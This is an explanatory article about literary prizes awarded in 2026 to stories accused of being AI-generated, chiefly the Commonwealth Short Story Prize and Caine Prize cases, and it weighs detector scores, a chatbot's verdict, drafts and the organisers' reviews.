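# Literary prizes awarded to apparently AI-generated stories

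## What happened in 2026 and how a story prize works

In 2026 several literary prizes went to stories that readers, journalists or detection software attributed to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the accused authors deny using AI. The organisers of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize and the Caine Prize for African Writing investigated their winners and cleared them. In France, a novelist also denied accusations of using AI. A French jury then dropped the novel from its longlist, and the author's publisher in Quebec later broke off relations. On 15 October 2026, with two of these cases still open, the British magazine Prospect released a podcast episode, *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author*, and asked whether it matters that prizes are going to "apparently AI-generated stories".

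The guest was Alys Key, a technology journalist who edits the *Londoner*. She spoke with Alona Ferber and Imaan Irfan of Prospect about how AI is shaping literature, including whether struggle is necessary to writing. They discussed accusations that others had made elsewhere, and Prospect did not present the episode as an investigation of any story.

### The events of 2026

- By 19 May: Social media users accuse Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, a regional winner of the Commonwealth prize, of using AI. Nazir and all the other shortlisted writers deny using it, according to the director-general of the foundation that runs the prize, Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*.
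- 22 June: Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, clears all five regional winners after a month-long review.
- 30 June: Nazir wins the overall prize, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026).
- 21 September: Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, wins the Fnac novel prize, an award run by a French retail chain. Repeating Islands' *Thélyson Orélien Wins the 2026 FNAC Novel Prize* (2026) traces the claim that AI wrote almost all of the book to an anonymous account on X. Orélien rejects it and both of his publishers back him, according to 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026).
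- 25 September: The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, drops the novel from its longlist despite Orélien's denial. Its stated reason, in Agence France-Presse's *L’Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection* (2026), is the integrity of the prize.
- 6 October: Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe wins the Caine Prize for "The Blue Fighter".
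- 11 October: The Caine Prize opens a review after *The Atlantic* reports that Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classed nearly the whole story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denies using AI, as he told Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*.
- 15 October: Prospect releases its episode.
- 21 October: Boréal, Orélien's publisher in Quebec, drops him after an outside review reportedly found traces of AI in his working files. Orélien had denied that a machine wrote any sentence. The case appears in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of such awards on James Yu's website.
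- 11 November: The Caine Prize's trustees announce, on the Caine Prize's *Press* page, that their review found no evidence of AI and that Kundizeza's award stands.

The Prospect episode came nine days after Kundizeza won and almost four weeks before the trustees cleared him. The word "apparently" matched the state of suspicion that day, but it fitted some cases better than others. Kundizeza's award was under review. Orélien had lost his place on the Goncourt longlist, but Boréal had not yet broken with him. The Commonwealth Foundation, however, had cleared Nazir's story nearly four months earlier, so anyone who still called it apparently AI-generated in October was disagreeing with a finished review, as they were free to do.

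The argument continued after the November decision. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), broadcast on 5 December, covered the reliability of detectors and possible racial bias among the accusers.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted writing

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the program predicts the next word (or piece of a word) in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the program can plausibly continue almost any text. To write, it computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Companies train their models further to follow requests, so a user can ask for a 3,000-word story set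 in a lighthouse and get one within a minute or so.

The problem differs from ordinary plagiarism, in which the writer copies from a source that a search can find. A language model usually produces sentences that nobody has published before, so there is usually no source to search for. The story doesn't normally carry a label showing where it came from, so a reader who suspects that a machine wrote it has only the wording to judge by. An AI detector, which is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, also relies only on the wording.

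People use language models in very different ways, and the word "AI" in an accusation can refer to any of them. A text is AI-generated if a language model produced most of its sentences, and AI-assisted if a person wrote it with some help from a model, such as ideas, editing or individual passages.

Some prize-winning stories are clearly AI-generated, while others appear to have involved very little AI. *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists a Chinese science fiction story from 2023 for which Shen Yang had a model produce the title, prose, illustrations and pen name over 66 rounds of prompting. "Genome Tower" by Shamizui won the top prize in Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award in 2026, and the only AI use its author disclosed was apparently the name of an invented disease. The Hoshi award allows AI, and its organisers still counted the story among the year's AI-assisted winners.

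Stories written partly by AI are harder to classify. Rino Takinouchi won another Hoshi prize in 2026 with "Erinnerung". ChatGPT supplied the first material, and Takinouchi then fixed its muddled pronouns and broken logic, replaced dated phrases, wrote new scientific content and changed the ending. Whether the story counts as generated or assisted depends on how much of ChatGPT's wording survived, which an outsider can't tell from the printed version. Such cases are fairly common, at least where the rules permit them. The Hoshi organisers counted 491 of their 2,107 entries, nearly a quarter, as partly AI-created.

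The distinction also matters for the disputed awards. *The Atlantic*'s report on Kundizeza concerned AI-generated text in the full sense, because the detector had flagged everything except a quotation from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied the allegation, and the Caine Prize later cleared the writer. The finding against Orélien is much vaguer. According to Chauvin's *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026), Boréal made its decision after formal confirmation that AI had a part in the novel. But *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that Boréal also said it did not know how large that part was. The reported evidence came from metadata, the information a file stores about how it was made. Traces of an AI tool in a file could in principle come from anything between a round of corrections and the writing of whole chapters. Orélien denied that AI wrote any of the sentences.

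### From entry to award

Short story prizes vary, but the Commonwealth prize is a good example because its organisers publish much of their procedure. The Commonwealth Foundation, an intergovernmental body, funds and runs the prize. Entry is free and open to adult citizens of any Commonwealth country.

Writers normally enter through an online form between 1 September and 1 November. The Commonwealth Foundation's *2025 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Eligibility and entry rules* (2024) allows each writer one unpublished story of 2,000 to 5,000 words. The writer's name goes on the form but must not appear on the manuscript, so that its assessors do not know who sent it.

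The 2026 prize received 7,806 stories, the second-highest number in its history according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*. At the permitted lengths, that is between 16 and 39 million words. This is too much for a panel of judges to read, so a larger group of readers from the literary world first works through the entries anonymously in several rounds. Other readers assess the stories submitted in languages such as Bengali, Malay or Swahili, and the Foundation has the best of these translated. The Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* puts the resulting longlist at 200 stories. The 2026 longlist was slightly shorter, with fewer than 200 stories according to the Foundation's *Longlisted stories for the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). The first readers, most of whom are never publicly named, therefore reject more than 97% of entries.

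The longlist goes to a panel of six, made up of a chair (the novelist Louise Doughty in 2026) and one judge from each of five regions: Africa, Asia, Canada and Europe, the Caribbean, and the Pacific. All the judges read stories from all the regions. They choose a shortlist of about 25 stories, and from it a winner for each region. In 2026 the Foundation announced the shortlist on 14 April. One of the five regional winners then takes the overall prize. A regional winner receives £2,500 and the overall winner £5,000.

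Publication comes between the last two steps. The Foundation publishes the shortlisted stories in its online magazine, *adda*, and in 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners online. For writers early in their careers, this exposure may well be worth more than the prize money.

Other prizes put the stages in a different order. The Caine Prize, worth $10,000, takes only stories published in print or online within the past five years, and Caine Prize's *How to Enter* requires publishers, not authors, to submit them. An editor has therefore accepted every Caine story before a judge sees it. Editors at *The Shallow Tales Review* accepted "The Blue Fighter". The Fnac prize is for novels, and it has a panel of 800 readers and booksellers instead of a small jury, according to *Le guide du Prix du Roman Fnac* (Cordier, 2026).

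### Where the organisers take authorship on trust

At every stage of reading, the Commonwealth judges assess how good a story is. The question of who wrote it comes up only at entry, when the writer accepts a rule that the story must be "the entrant's own work". The 2025 rules are no more specific than that and do not mention AI. A copy of the 2026 rules on the website Creative Writing News has the same phrase.

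A writer's nationality also decides whether an entry is eligible, and the Foundation asks for proof of it before selecting the winners. The rules don't provide for similar proof of authorship. One reason is that no document can establish who wrote a story the way a passport establishes nationality. Another is that, until a few years ago, the main risk was that somebody had copied a published story, which an alert reader or a search engine might catch.

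The phrase "own work" is also less clear than it used to be. It surely excludes a story that a model wrote from a one-line request, but honest entrants could disagree about whether it excludes a story whose writer asked a model to suggest an ending or smooth the grammar.

Anonymity makes the prize rely more on trust. It stops judges from favouring friends or famous names, and it has helped the prize find new writers. All five regional winners of 2026 were on the shortlist for the first time. But a judge who doesn't know the author can't compare the story with earlier work or ask how it came about. And as Farook pointed out in May, many finalists are at the start of their careers, so even after the organisers match names to stories, there may be little earlier work to look at.

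The Foundation chose not to run the entries through a detector. Farook gave two reasons. The stories are unpublished, so handing them to an outside company's software raises questions of consent and ownership, and the tools also make mistakes. Until something better exists, Farook wrote, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". The tools' mistakes are probably the harder problem, because an organiser could address consent and ownership by asking entrants for permission.

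The Caine Prize also trusted its authors, but indirectly, through their publishers. Its judges could assume that a publisher had dealt with the author and edited the text, but the 2026 entry conditions did not ask the publisher to vouch for how the author had written the story. For the 2027 round, publishers and shortlisted writers must each supply a signed AI declaration stating whether and how the author used AI.

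By Farook's count, at least seven people read each of the winning Commonwealth stories before it won. The panel has six members, so most of those readings probably took place in the final stages. None of the readers was given the author's name. The regional winners then appeared on *Granta*'s website, where anyone could read them with the names attached and run them through software. Social media users did so within days. According to Dawn's *Short story contest marred by ‘AI allegations’* (2026), some thought they recognised the style of a language model in Nazir's prose, and others ran sections of the story through detectors. Nazir denied using AI, and the Foundation, which had no record of how any of the five stories were written, had to start asking the writers for their drafts.

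## The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" takes place in rural Trinidad. Vishnu Mohammed, a poor farmer with a young wife, Sita, and a small child, becomes obsessed with Zoongie, who works in the village rum shop. He plans to kill Sita by tricking her into falling down a well in a hidden grove, but the plan goes wrong. Sharma Taylor, the Jamaican writer who judged the Caribbean entries, called the language "sublime" on the Commonwealth Foundation's prize page and admired how the grove becomes a living presence.

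Nazir, a business consultant, had published very little. Lovelace, in *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence*, found only two books by him on Amazon, self-published in 2018 and 2019.

### How the accusation began

Press accounts differ by several days on when Nazir won the regional award. The Foundation had scheduled the announcement for 13 May. A Global Voices journalist received the news on Monday 11 May, under an embargo that ended on Wednesday 13 May (*The serpent in the code*, 2026). *Granta* seems to have put the five winning stories online a day early, since both Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, and Defector's *The Written Word Is Having A Rough Week* (2026) give Tuesday 12 May. Barney (2026), in the online magazine *UnHerd*, dates the awards to 15 May, and Landymore, in *It's a Lit Mag World*, says *Granta* published the story on a Saturday,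 presumably the 16th. The earlier dates are more likely because they fit the Foundation's timetable.

The accusation spread on Monday 18 May. Nabeel Qureshi, a writer and AI researcher, wrote on X that a "ChatGPT-generated story" had won the prize. Qureshi pointed to its phrasing, especially sentences with the pattern "not x, but y". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who studies how AI affects work and education, wrote on Bluesky that the award looked like "a Turing Test of sorts". In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell whether written answers came from a machine or a person.

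The comparison is loose, because nobody had asked the prize judges to decide whether a person wrote the story. James O'Sullivan, whom Global Voices quoted, writes about the statistical study of literary style and drew a different lesson from the comparison. He argued that if readers could reliably recognise machine prose, they would not need a test, so by using the phrase Mollick had conceded that reading alone couldn't settle the matter.

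According to Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI*, Mollick had a hunch about "The Serpent in the Grove", ran it through Pangram and got a score of 100%. Pangram divides a text into segments, classifies each one, and reports the AI fraction, which is the share it classifies as AI-written. A score of 100% therefore means that Pangram classified every segment of the story as AI-written. The score doesn't measure confidence, and the classification could still be wrong. Mollick noted that the tool more often misses AI-written prose than wrongly flags human prose.

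*The New York Times* consulted two specialists who were less confident, the German news site Heise reported. Nicholas Andrews, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, warned that detectors make many mistakes on creative writing with unusual constructions, because their training data often lacks such writing. Jack Grieve, a linguist at the University of Birmingham, read the story and found it neither obviously machine-made nor obviously human. Gizmodo argued that the accusers had offered nothing close to proof.

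### The other regional winners

Suspicion soon spread to two more of the five winners. The journalist Vauhini Vara, writing in *The Atlantic*, asked Jenna Russell to run past and present winning stories through Pangram. Russell is a doctoral candidate at the University of Maryland and a research scientist at Pangram, so this was not an independent check of the tool. In the extract that Longreads published, Vara reported that Pangram flagged all of Nazir's story, all of "The Bastion's Shadow" by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta, and 89% of "Mehendi Nights" by Sharon Aruparayil of India. It flagged almost none of the earlier winners.

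Scroll.in gave a figure of 88% for Aruparayil, and Barney gave 92%. Such small differences show that a story's AI fraction isn't fixed. Russell did not name the other two regional winners, Lisa-Anne Julien of South Africa and Holly Ann Miller of New Zealand, among the flagged writers.

The public learned of DeMicoli's and Aruparayil's replies mainly through others. Farook, the Foundation's director-general, announced on 19 May that every shortlisted writer had personally stated that no AI was used. *Granta* later wrote that the authors had "strongly rejected" the accusations, and Vara wrote of their "categorical denials". The Foundation's review cleared both writers and Nazir.

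Vara suggested that a writer who had used a model might have learned that it is safe to deny it, because detectors are fallible and AI use is harder to prove than copying. But a writer who hadn't used a model would deny it just as firmly, so the denials are weak evidence either way. Deciding between the two explanations requires other evidence, such as drafts.

### Doubts about who the writers were

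Some critics went further and asked whether the winners existed. Barney argued that four of the five had left suspiciously few traces online. DeMicoli's biography mentioned essays without naming where they had appeared, Miller had a private Instagram account, and Aruparayil's account was five weeks old. When *UnHerd* asked about this, a spokesperson for the Foundation replied, "They are real people," and said it had held discussions with each author.

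Barney's evidence was poor because the prize exists to find unknown writers, so an honest winner would be expected to have a thin publication record. Barney also found some contrary evidence, since the websites of two Indian literary awards listed Aruparayil as a finalist in 2025. According to the Foundation, Miller had only begun creative writing that year.

Nazir's photograph was a more serious problem. Lovelace ran the portrait from the Foundation's website through Hive Moderation, an AI-image detector, which rated it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. In July, UnHerd (2026) quoted screenshots, since deleted, of a conversation in which Nazir told the Trinidadian novelist Kevin Jared Hosein that the picture "definitely had AI in it". Nazir said that he had posed in an old T-shirt, and that people in India who needed a portrait because he was due to join a company's board had added a suit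 and perhaps tidied his beard.

*UnHerd* asked why Nazir had been "impersonating" a board member, but Nazir said he was supposed to become one. Hosein, who won the Caribbean regional prize in 2015, raised a better objection by asking why, if Nazir was willing to mislead the Foundation with a photograph, he would stop there.

Nazir let the Foundation use an AI-altered photograph of him, apparently without mentioning the alteration. This is some reason to treat his assurances with care, but it is much weaker evidence about the story, because plenty of people would let software improve a portrait and still write their own fiction. Erica Wagner, who interviewed Nazir for *The Observer*, wondered why someone who found it hard to get a decent picture shouldn't use the available tools.

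Nazir's enthusiasm for AI also counted against him with many readers. He often posted about it on LinkedIn, and eight months before the scandal he gave the example of a writer and an AI exploring creative territory that neither could reach alone. Kejera, a Gambian writer whom the Commonwealth judges shortlisted in 2020 and who distrusts detectors, thought that such statements made the rush to judgment "at least plausible". They show that Nazir knew writers could work with AI and approved of it in principle, but not that he did so in this case. Someone planning to deceive a prize might also have had reason to delete them.

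### Nazir's account of how he writes

Nazir denied using AI to write the story. In a LinkedIn post he called detectors "completely unreliable" and argued that they misclassify highly polished human prose as machine prose. He told the Foundation that the story began in his childhood, when he walked to school each day past rum shops full of cane workers and listened to their talk.

He also told *The Observer* that chronic health conditions make it physically impossible for him to type at a desk for long periods, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and follows this with "minimal keyboard editing". Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), citing Bangladesh's *Daily Star*, reports that in the Foundation's film about the regional winners he described completing six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone. Because he had only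 a few lines of text at a time, he refined each one before going on to the next.

Minimal editing can be compatible with six or seven drafts, since a writer who can't type for long can revise a sentence by dictating it again. Hosein complained that the story never stayed with a moment long enough to sustain any emotion and offered only ideas of emotion, which Hosein took as typical of AI fiction. A writer who polishes a few lines at a time on a small screen could plausibly end up with the same fault, though this is only a guess.

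RealClearBooks' *Don't Sleep on Readers* (2026) raised the more important question of which software Farook used. Simple dictation software transcribes speech. Some newer programs also pass the transcript through a language model, which corrects the grammar and may rephrase whole sentences. A writer using one of these could end up with a good deal of the model's wording and sincerely believe that no AI was involved. Farook did not name the program in any of the Foundation's three statements.

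Such a clean-up could explain a high detector score, but probably not the similes that readers mocked most, such as the girl who "smiled like sunrise over a sink". A program that only tidies a transcript is unlikely to invent similes, so they probably came either from Nazir or from a model that somebody had asked to do much more than tidy.

Wagner also noticed that Nazir's first LinkedIn message to her contained spelling mistakes and faulty grammar, and she asked what, if anything, this indicated about the polished story. It probably indicates little. Nazir had said that typing was hard for him, and a quick message to a stranger is unlikely to read like the seventh draft of a competition entry.

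### *Granta* asks a chatbot

*Granta* had published the regional winners every year since the prize began in 2012. Its editors copy-edited the stories, but the magazine had no part in choosing them. Sigrid Rausing, the publisher, told Lovelace that the magazine was "alarmed" by the speculation about Nazir. She then issued a longer statement, Rausing (2026), which attracted almost as much attention as the story.

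*Granta* had given "The Serpent in the Grove" to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". At the end of its reply, however, it added that a few passages, in particular one about Zoongie's morning greeting and one about an acre of farmland, had a kind of odd, specific detail that models rarely produce unprompted. If the story had a human core, Claude wrote, it was in those passages, and AI had elaborated around them.

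This is weak evidence because of how language models work. When somebody gives a chatbot a story and asks whether a machine wrote it, the chatbot generates a plausible answer word by word, as it would for any other question. In this case, a plausible answer looks like literary criticism. Claude has no record of what ChatGPT or any other company's model has written, so it can judge only by the story's wording.

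A dedicated detector also judges a text only by its wording, but its makers train it on texts of known origin and can test it on others to measure its error rate. Rausing cited no error rate for Claude, and without one nobody can tell how often a reply of "almost certainly" is right. The wording of the question may also have affected the answer. Asking a chatbot whether a text is AI-generated invites it to look for signs that it is, and a differently worded question, or the same question on another day, might have produced a different verdict.

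*Granta* could have asked Claude the same question about a dozen Commonwealth winners on its website from the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This would have shown how often Claude labelled a story as AI-generated when it almost certainly had a human author. Rausing did not mention running such a test.

Claude's reply also conflicts with the Pangram result, although people tended to cite the two together. Both indicated that AI was involved, but Pangram classified every segment of the story as AI-written, while Claude's reply identified two passages as the most likely to be human-written. Either a human wrote those passages and Pangram's figure of 100% was too high, or AI wrote them and the details that Claude's reply cited were not signs of a human writer.

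Rausing treated the reply as inconclusive, writing that the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism" and that "perhaps we never will know". She found it ironic that, apart from human hunches, AI was the most efficient tool for exposing AI, and added that the AI-generated criticism of these writers might itself reflect a bias. *Granta* would keep the stories online until the Foundation reached a conclusion.

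On 19 June, by UnHerd's dating, *Granta* announced that the board of the Granta Trust had decided to end all external publishing partnerships, including the one with the prize, "for the sake of our own editorial integrity". According to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*, the board objected to partnerships in which the magazine has no editorial control. *Granta* kept the 2026 stories on its website, in the public interest.

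*Granta* announced its withdrawal three days before the Foundation published the result of its review, and the Foundation was already answering a question about the withdrawal on 22 June. Brittle Paper (2026), a site covering African literature, reversed this order, describing *Granta* as distancing itself from the prize even after the Foundation had cleared the writers, and inferred that the clearance had not restored confidence. Because the withdrawal came first, it can't count as a judgment on the review. It wasn't a finding against Nazir either, since the board's reason would apply to any partner whose choices *Granta* had to print unseen. But the magazine did not return after the review, and in October Kejera was still describing the May publication as the last one.

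### The Foundation's three statements

The Foundation responded to the accusations in three steps, changing its position along the way. In the first statement, on 19 May, Farook said the prize doesn't use detectors because the entries are unpublished and the tools make mistakes, and defended the judging as "robust". Farook also argued that writers have an advantage over the tools because they can explain how a story came about and what inspired it. All the shortlisted writers had denied using AI, and "upon further consultation, the Foundation has confirmed this".

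That last claim was too strong one day after Mollick's post, because the drafts had not yet been examined and the writers repeating their denials did not confirm them. Lovelace complained that the Foundation had not explained how it confirmed anything, beyond asking the writers.

By 19 May, the concern about unpublished manuscripts no longer applied to the five winning stories. They had been on *Granta*'s website for a week, readers had already run them through AI detectors, and the Foundation had only five authors to ask for consent.

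The refusal probably made little difference to the evidence, because the Pangram scores were already public and another run would have added almost nothing. The weight the Foundation gave those scores mattered more. In June Farook accepted that detectors can be "useful indicators", though not conclusive on their own. Farook did not explain how the review had interpreted three such strong indications among five winners.

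In the second statement, on 22 May, the Foundation promised a full review of the judging process. Most of the statement concerned the treatment of the writers. Farook wrote that the Foundation owed them a duty of care while they faced global attention for the first time, and regretted the tone of the debate and the suspicion of winners from earlier years. Around the same time, Farook told *The New York Times* that organisations should avoid "a kneejerk reaction to the general hysteria".

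Some of the Foundation's critics shared part of this concern. O'Sullivan, who saw several warning signs in Nazir's prose, didn't want machine-written stories to win prizes, but he didn't think a screenshot from a detector and a post on Bluesky should be enough to label someone a fraud. Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* asks what would happen to Nazir's reputation if the evidence turned out to be circumstantial and wrong.

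The third statement, on 22 June, announced that the award would go ahead. Over the previous month, the Foundation had held detailed discussions with all five regional winners about how they worked, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. On that basis, Farook was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories".

This was better evidence than anyone had offered in May. Dated drafts can show how a story changed over weeks, which the finished text can't. Interviews also help. Global Voices compared them to a thesis examination, where a candidate who can defend the work in detail is probably its author. Both kinds of evidence have limits, since a person could ask a model for rough drafts, and someone who had closely revised a machine's story might discuss it fluently. But faking a convincing set of dated files takes planning, and five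 writers in five countries satisfied the Foundation. If the files were as full as Farook's description suggests, they should count for more than a detector score.

The Foundation published none of the drafts or notes, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were. It gave no separate findings for the five stories, and it didn't name the people who examined the files or say whether any of them had experience with digital evidence. It also didn't explain what it would have counted as using AI "to write" a story, so readers can't tell whether the review covered dictation software, grammar correction or help with ideas.

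Some of this is reasonable, since writers may not want the public to see their drafts. But the Foundation could have described the evidence without reproducing it, for example by giving the number of drafts of each story and the dates of the first and last. In May it had promised *The Bookseller*, a British trade magazine, a "transparent review of the selection process", but it produced only a few paragraphs that the public had to take on trust. The Foundation was also reviewing its own prize, with advice from the judges who had picked the stories, and a different answer would have embarrassed both the Foundation and the judges.

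The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reported that all entrants had to confirm that they had written without AI assistance. But according to Farook, entrants confirmed only that the submission was their own original work, and the shortlisted writers made a separate statement about AI. A winner who had used a model lightly might therefore have broken no clear rule, but would have made a false statement.

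### The overall award and the 2027 prize

On 30 June the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner in an online film featuring all five regional winners. Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called the story "original, poetic and deeply moving".

Taylor had given fuller reasons in May, praising the precision of Nazir's language, its sharp sensory detail, and the way it entwined labour, landscape and memory with "remarkable economy". Other Caribbean writers disagreed sharply with her about the story's quality. Marlon James, the Jamaican novelist who won the Booker Prize, asked people to forget AI for a moment and consider that a story with the simile about the sink had won an international competition. Hosein thought Nazir's metaphors served neither the characters nor the plot.

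Poor similes don't prove that a machine wrote them, and James's remark didn't depend on that. The judges almost certainly knew of the allegations when they chose the overall winner, because the Foundation had consulted them during its review. They still gave Nazir the larger prize, which showed confidence in the story and the review but added no evidence about how Nazir wrote the story.

The dispute continued. In July UnHerd still described the three flagged stories as most likely AI-generated. In an October essay, Kejera called Nazir's story flawed and detectors unreliable, and rejected the idea that the prize rewards stories written to a formula. On 5 December NPR reported that an official "human-centered" review had found the allegations unfounded.

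Farook did acknowledge in June that the prize could improve how it verifies originality, and had begun talks with other organisations about the proper use of detectors in literary prizes. The Commonwealth Foundation has moved the opening of entries for the 2027 prize from September 2026, when it would normally have been, to January 2027 so that it can review the judging process, entry rules and submission guidelines. Some outlets called this postponement a suspension, but the Foundation has told writers that it looks forward to reading their stories in January. In early December it still listed the prize as closed, and warned that the details on its page, including its assurance that people read the entries at every stage, might change.

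## The 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a 37-year-old writer from Zimbabwe, won the Caine Prize on 6 October 2026 with his short story "The Blue Fighter", just over three months after Jamir Nazir won the overall Commonwealth prize. On 11 October Vauhini Vara, who had also reported on the Commonwealth winners, wrote in *The Atlantic* that the detector Pangram classed the story as machine-written, and added her own objections to the writing. Kundizeza denied using AI, and a month later the prize's trustees cleared him.

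The trustees disclosed more about their review than the Commonwealth Foundation had. They gave the number of drafts, a figure for the hours of work and the months in which Kundizeza did it, so outsiders can at least consider how well this evidence fits the accusation.

### A poem about fish tanks

"The Blue Fighter" is about Tinashe, a boy in suburban Harare whose father leaves a secure job and becomes obsessed with exotic fish. The hobby ruins the family's finances during a period of hyperinflation.

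Kundizeza explained where the idea for the story came from in a radio interview the day after the award, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). At an event in Ghana in 2025, he heard the South African poet Vangile Gantsho read a poem about her father's obsession with building fish tanks. Kundizeza's own father had quit his job as an accountant to grow tomatoes. The father in the story draws on both men, and Kundizeza added fictionalised details from his life around 2002, when Zimbabwe's economic troubles began.

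*The Shallow Tales Review*, a Nigerian online magazine, published the story later in 2025. The Caine Prize announced its shortlist of five on 3 September 2026 (Literary Hub, *Here’s the 2026 shortlist for the Caine Prize for African Writing*, 2026). Bola Mosuro, the chair of judges, called the winning story "gripping, moving and beautifully crafted" and said its "deceptively simple" telling had a lasting impact (Literary Hub, *Read the winning story of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing*, 2026). Kundizeza said on the Caine Prize's *2026 Winner* page that he had been writing for several years, "just fitting it around everything else in my life".

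The winner receives £10,000, or about $13,000. The BBC gives both figures and NPR gives the dollar figure. Mutsaka, reporting for the Associated Press, put the award at $10,000, probably by attaching a dollar sign to the sum in pounds.

### The article in *The Atlantic*

Vara put the story through Pangram, which flagged all of it except an excerpt from a poem by another author. She also tested the previous Caine Prize-winning stories and a story Kundizeza published in 2021, and Pangram classed all of them as entirely human-written.

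This was a better test than *Granta*'s question to Claude in May, because Vara also ran the tool on other stories. *The Atlantic* later counted 25 previous winners. The prize is annual, so most of them were writing before ChatGPT existed. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human story in ten, the chance of it flagging none of 25 would be only about 7%. If it wrongly flagged one in fifty, the chance would be about 60%. Vara's comparison therefore makes a high error rate unlikely, but it can't rule out an occasional mistake.

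The comparison may also overstate the detector's accuracy. Its developers might have trained it on prize-winning stories that have been online for years, and a detector usually does better on texts it was trained on. A 2025 story by a little-known writer would be a harder test.

If Kundizeza's English in general had triggered the detector, the 2021 story would probably have been flagged too. An innocent explanation of the score therefore has to involve something particular to "The Blue Fighter", such as its style or subject. The detector's treatment of the quoted poem is less informative, because verse looks so different from narrative prose that software could separate the two without any information about who wrote either.

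Vara also thought the story was poor. She called it "maudlin and full of tired tropes", as quoted in allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* (2026), and wrote that its narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot". On *Front Row*, a BBC radio arts programme, she pointed to the story's many metaphors and "X but Y" sentences, both of which she considered common in AI-generated text. Her example, about the mother in the story, begins "Not with anger, but with the quiet resignation of someone".

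Readers of the Commonwealth winner had complained about a similar pattern. It seems common in machine prose, but novelists used it long before language models existed, so a single example is weak evidence. A count of such sentences per thousand words, compared with the count for earlier Caine winners, would be more persuasive.

The complaint about quality is even weaker evidence, as it was with Nazir's similes, and the judges who read "The Blue Fighter" admired it. Nhlandla Duba, a Zimbabwean linguist who researches English literature at the University of Pretoria, wrote on X that the story "sounds human". Neither Duba nor Vara could check their impression against how Kundizeza actually wrote. Vara's reading would add something to the Pangram score only if she formed it before she saw the score, since a reader who already expects a chatbot's writing will probably see signs of it.

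She also told *Front Row* that the 2021 story was "really good" and so different in tone that it seemed to be by another person. Kundizeza replied that writers don't work from "a single fixed template" and that one can change style or improve substantially in "five or more years". He wrote "The Blue Fighter" in 2025, so the gap was only four years, but that is still plenty of time for a writer to change. A story told simply and with a lot of feeling may well sound unlike the same author's other work.

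### How strong the allegation was

The *Atlantic* ran the article under a headline saying that another literary prizewinner "Seems to Be AI". In the first version of Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026), James Folta wrote that Vara was claiming that Kundizeza had used AI. By that evening, Literary Hub had changed the sentence to say that Vara had suggested AI use was probable. The revised wording is closer to the headline and to Vara's statement on *Front Row* that no detector is completely accurate.

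Kundizeza told NPR that he first thought the article was a misunderstanding he could easily clear up. He then began to worry that it would derail his career, and he described its tone as "very, very, very damning".

The speed of publication caused almost as much anger as the claim. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's board of trustees, told the BBC that she heard of the allegation on a Friday and the article came out that Sunday. She wished the magazine had done a "real human investigation" alongside the Pangram test before "tainting this winner".

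Wakatama had a point, because the prize couldn't realistically collect and examine drafts from the year before in two days over a weekend. The article would have lost little by waiting, since the story had been in print since 2025, and the drafts were the one kind of evidence that could have supported or undermined the score. *The Atlantic* could reply that the story was public, the award was news and a journalist can't compel anyone to hand over files.

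Several African writers and publishers objected that such accusations are made mainly against Black authors. Wale Lawal, the Nigerian founder of *The Republic* magazine, called the article racist and unethical, and the Zimbabwean novelist Joe Ruzvidzo compared the use of detectors to police "stop-and-frisk". The Nigerian publisher Modupe Daramola asked why anyone should treat Pangram's assessment as definitive when the tool is itself "AI-powered". A program can be good at recognising the output of other programs, so this alone is no reason to distrust Pangram, but it is a reason to ask how it has been tested.

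### Kundizeza's denial

Kundizeza posted a statement on X late on 13 October, two days after the article. He wrote that he had not used generative AI to write the story, that it was "entirely my own work", and that it had "a concrete, documented history". He traced the story to a writers' residency in Ghana run by LOATAD, a library of African and diaspora literature, where he read Gantsho's poem "my father's hands".

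He had told the BBC about the poem on 7 October, four days before *The Atlantic* published anything, so he did not invent this explanation in response to the accusation. The two accounts differ only in that the BBC reported that he heard the poem, while he wrote in the statement that he read it. This is hardly a contradiction, since people who enjoy a poem at a reading often look for the text afterwards.

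The account of the story's personal origin explains why a Zimbabwean writer would write about a father, a lost profession and a houseful of fish tanks. But it is only weak evidence about who wrote the sentences, because a person can give a language model an idea from their own life as easily as an invented one.

Kundizeza also argued that he had no motive, because nobody would write a story expressly to win such a competitive and uncertain prize. This is plausible, especially since publishers, not authors, submit stories to the Caine Prize. But winning a prize is only one possible motive. A writer could also use a model to finish a story faster or get it into a magazine.

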